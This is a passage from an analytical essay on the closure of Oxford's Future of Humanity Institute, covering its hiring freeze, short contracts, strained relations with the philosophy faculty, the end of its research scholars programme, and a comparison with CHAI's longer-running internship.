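FHI's short contracts made it unusually vulnerable to a hiring freeze. Sandberg explained that dismissing someone was practically impossible at the university, so FHI gave new staff contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. This let it take risks on unusual candidates, but it needed a steady supply of new ones. FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. If all 40 reached the end of a first contract during a freeze and 30% stayed, 12 would be left. The governance team's departure caused part of the actual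 decline, but the short contracts would have shrunk FHI anyway.

### What FHI and the university said

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy". It listed the freeze and the decision not to renew contracts, and mentioned no mistakes of its own.

Sandberg also blamed the faculty, describing "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in the final years. But in a section on FHI's failures, he said it had put too little effort into university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He said it had also made several serious missteps by misjudging how other parts of the university would take a message, and had kept its informal early structure for too long as it grew. Sandberg had spent 18 years at FHI and was writing its epitaph, so these admissions are better evidence than his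 complaints about the faculty.

A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considered the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI. According to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university told the student newspaper that the decision was difficult and thanked the research team, but neither statement gave a reason for the closure.

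Bostrom told Ough that the university had told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him, but this is the only specific explanation attributed to Oxford, and it comes second-hand from the director of the institute the university closed.

The fullest history comes from Ough, who wrote a magazine article and a book chapter. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes complaints on both sides. FHI's staff complained of paperwork and delay, while the university reproved them for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, had written that FHI constantly suffered heavily for being uncooperative.

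Ough had much better access to FHI than to the faculty. Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to comment, and the university answered a detailed list of questions with its existing statement. The magazine discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. The incidents that embarrass FHI are probably reliable, since former staff had little reason to invent them. The people concerned have not responded to the account of how the faculty behaved.

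Cotton-Barratt showed Ough the resignation letter he wrote in August 2021. In it he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, writing that Bostrom delegated badly, invested little in communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter later reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom considered it well-meant but thought it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

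### What is known about motives

The freeze, the end of the contracts and the closure are well documented, but the faculty's reasons for them are not, because it has published no minutes or correspondence. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed the measures were meant to throttle FHI. Other people he spoke to suspected jealousy of FHI's money and fame, or a grudge against effective altruism. These are guesses by people who lost something, and nobody has yet produced a document to support them.

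A more mundane explanation is that FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it. By Ough's account, it had become the larger of the two, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. The scholars programme added a lot to its size. The first two intakes overlapped in Oxford, and if Sandberg's figure of 40 staff includes them, the 19 scholars were nearly half of the institute. Each needed a contract, and most would leave after two years and have to be replaced. An administrator could object to all this without having any view on FHI's research.

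The explanation also fits the reason Bostrom reported, and Sandberg wrote that the faculty had limited capacity to handle appointments. It fits some other facts less well. FHI's senior staff discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university, and having a chief executive manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They also negotiated a transfer to the Faculty of Physics, which the philosophy faculty should have welcomed if it only wanted less work. Staff suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the transfer, but the physicists may have decided against it themselves.

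The faculty probably did not object to FHI's subject itself, since it also housed the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similar questions about the long-term future in a more conventional academic style. That institute closed after FHI did. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with an entirely new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking" about AI.

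Many observers connected the closure with a scandal over a 1996 email in which Bostrom had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He published the email in January 2023 and apologised for it. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom said the university later told him, when he asked, that the email had played no part in the closure.

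Bostrom published the email more than two years after the freeze began, so it cannot explain the end of the scholars programme. In the forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a commenter who had been consulted in a review of FHI's position at Oxford wrote that relations were already highly dysfunctional before the controversy. The controversy may still have made FHI harder to rescue, because Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI during his suspension, and the university would not discuss FHI's future with them in his absence.

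FHI may have done itself harm earlier by asking Open Philanthropy, its main donor, to suggest to Oxford's vice-chancellor that FHI should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university did not take this well. The faculty, already irritated by FHI, may have seen the request as an attempt to bypass it.

### What ended and what carried on

When the scholars programme ended, newcomers lost the chance to earn a university salary for two years without a set research topic. No other programme in the field offered that combination in the late 2010s. After 2020, people who had several half-formed ideas and didn't want to start a doctorate had far fewer places to apply.

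People disagree about how much this mattered. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to understanding global risks. She objected to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers instead of studying the institutions that produce them all. She also thought Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political setting. Fin Moorhouse, another former research scholar, said he would remember his time there fondly. Neither was judging how well the programme trained people, which it could have done well even if much of the research was poor.

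Allan Dafoe set up FHI's Governance of AI Program in 2017, and it grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021, before FHI closed, most of this work moved out of the university and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg wrote that it left to get away from the faculty's restrictions and has since had great success. The centre has continued to run fellowships of about three months, in summer and winter, for people entering AI governance. These resemble FHI's old three-month governance visits more than the two-year scholars programme, and do not need a philosophy faculty to approve each appointment.

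FHI published what most of the scholars who left in 2020 did next, but it seems not to have done so for those who left later. By 2025 Moorhouse was working at Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford, unaffiliated with the university, that studies the transition to very capable AI. Ough writes in his book that Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior researchers, had joined him there. According to the magazine article, Ord was at the Oxford Martin School, and both may be right. Ough also mentions dozens of former FHI people at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, but doesn't distinguish scholars from permanent researchers.

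The doctoral students are even harder to trace. Their supervisors were in other departments, so the closure did not necessarily interrupt their degrees, though they would have lost their place at FHI. It is unknown where they went afterwards or whether FHI's money covered every student to the end.

To anyone wanting to start another FHI, Sandberg recommended tolerance for eccentrics, short contracts, very few planning meetings, and long-term funding with few restrictions, which he thought more valuable than a very large grant. He admitted that giving structure so little weight had sometimes backfired, as several scholars had complained in 2020. A colleague he quotes doubted that anyone could copy FHI from a template, because it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture.

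### Why CHAI's internship lasted longer

CHAI's latest confirmed internship round closed in October 2025, five years after FHI's last call for research scholars. Even if CHAI never runs another round, its internship lasted much longer than FHI's programme. The two differed in funding, placement length, host department and leadership, and some of these differences explain CHAI's longer run better than others.

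Lack of money explains almost none of this, since Open Philanthropy was a major funder of both CHAI and FHI, and FHI left much of its largest grant unspent. How the money was paid out may have mattered more. At least some of the stipends for CHAI's interns came through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit outside the university, whereas FHI's scholars had to be on Oxford's payroll.

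A short placement is easier for a host to approve than a two-year job. CHAI's mentors were mostly PhD students whom Berkeley had admitted anyway, so the number of interns could vary each year without CHAI creating permanent posts. If Berkeley had stopped CHAI from hiring staff for a year, the centre could probably still have found mentors.

But FHI's summer fellowship was short too, and it also stopped after 2020. FHI gave no reason in its notice. The freeze is an obvious possible cause, and so is a shortage of research scholars to act as mentors.

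The host department is a more promising explanation. CHAI's director, Stuart Russell, was a professor of computer science, and most of its interns did technical work that computer scientists would recognise as research. FHI, by contrast, was in a faculty of philosophy but employed mathematicians, biologists and policy analysts. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the philosophers valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Sandberg wrote that FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, and that the rules also disadvantaged anyone without a conventional academic background. The scholars programme was open to people with a first degree and little research experience, which made it a very poor fit for the faculty.

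However, the same faculty had housed FHI since 2005, and Bostrom had been director throughout, so a mismatch of disciplines does not explain why relations broke down around 2020, and his management is an incomplete explanation. But FHI had grown quickly after the grants of 2017 and 2018, partly by taking on research scholars, and several staff told Ough that relations worsened after Timpson became chair in 2018. Habits that the faculty could put up with in an institute of a few people may have become intolerable in one of 40. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020.

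The Centre for the Governance of AI is the closest thing to a test of why FHI closed. It kept its subject and much of its staff when it left Oxford, and it survived, which suggests that FHI did not close because of its research or a shortage of willing donors. But the governance team left the faculty and Bostrom's management at the same time, so its success does not show which had been the greater problem. Comparing FHI with CHAI does not show this either, because the two centres had different directors and different hosts.
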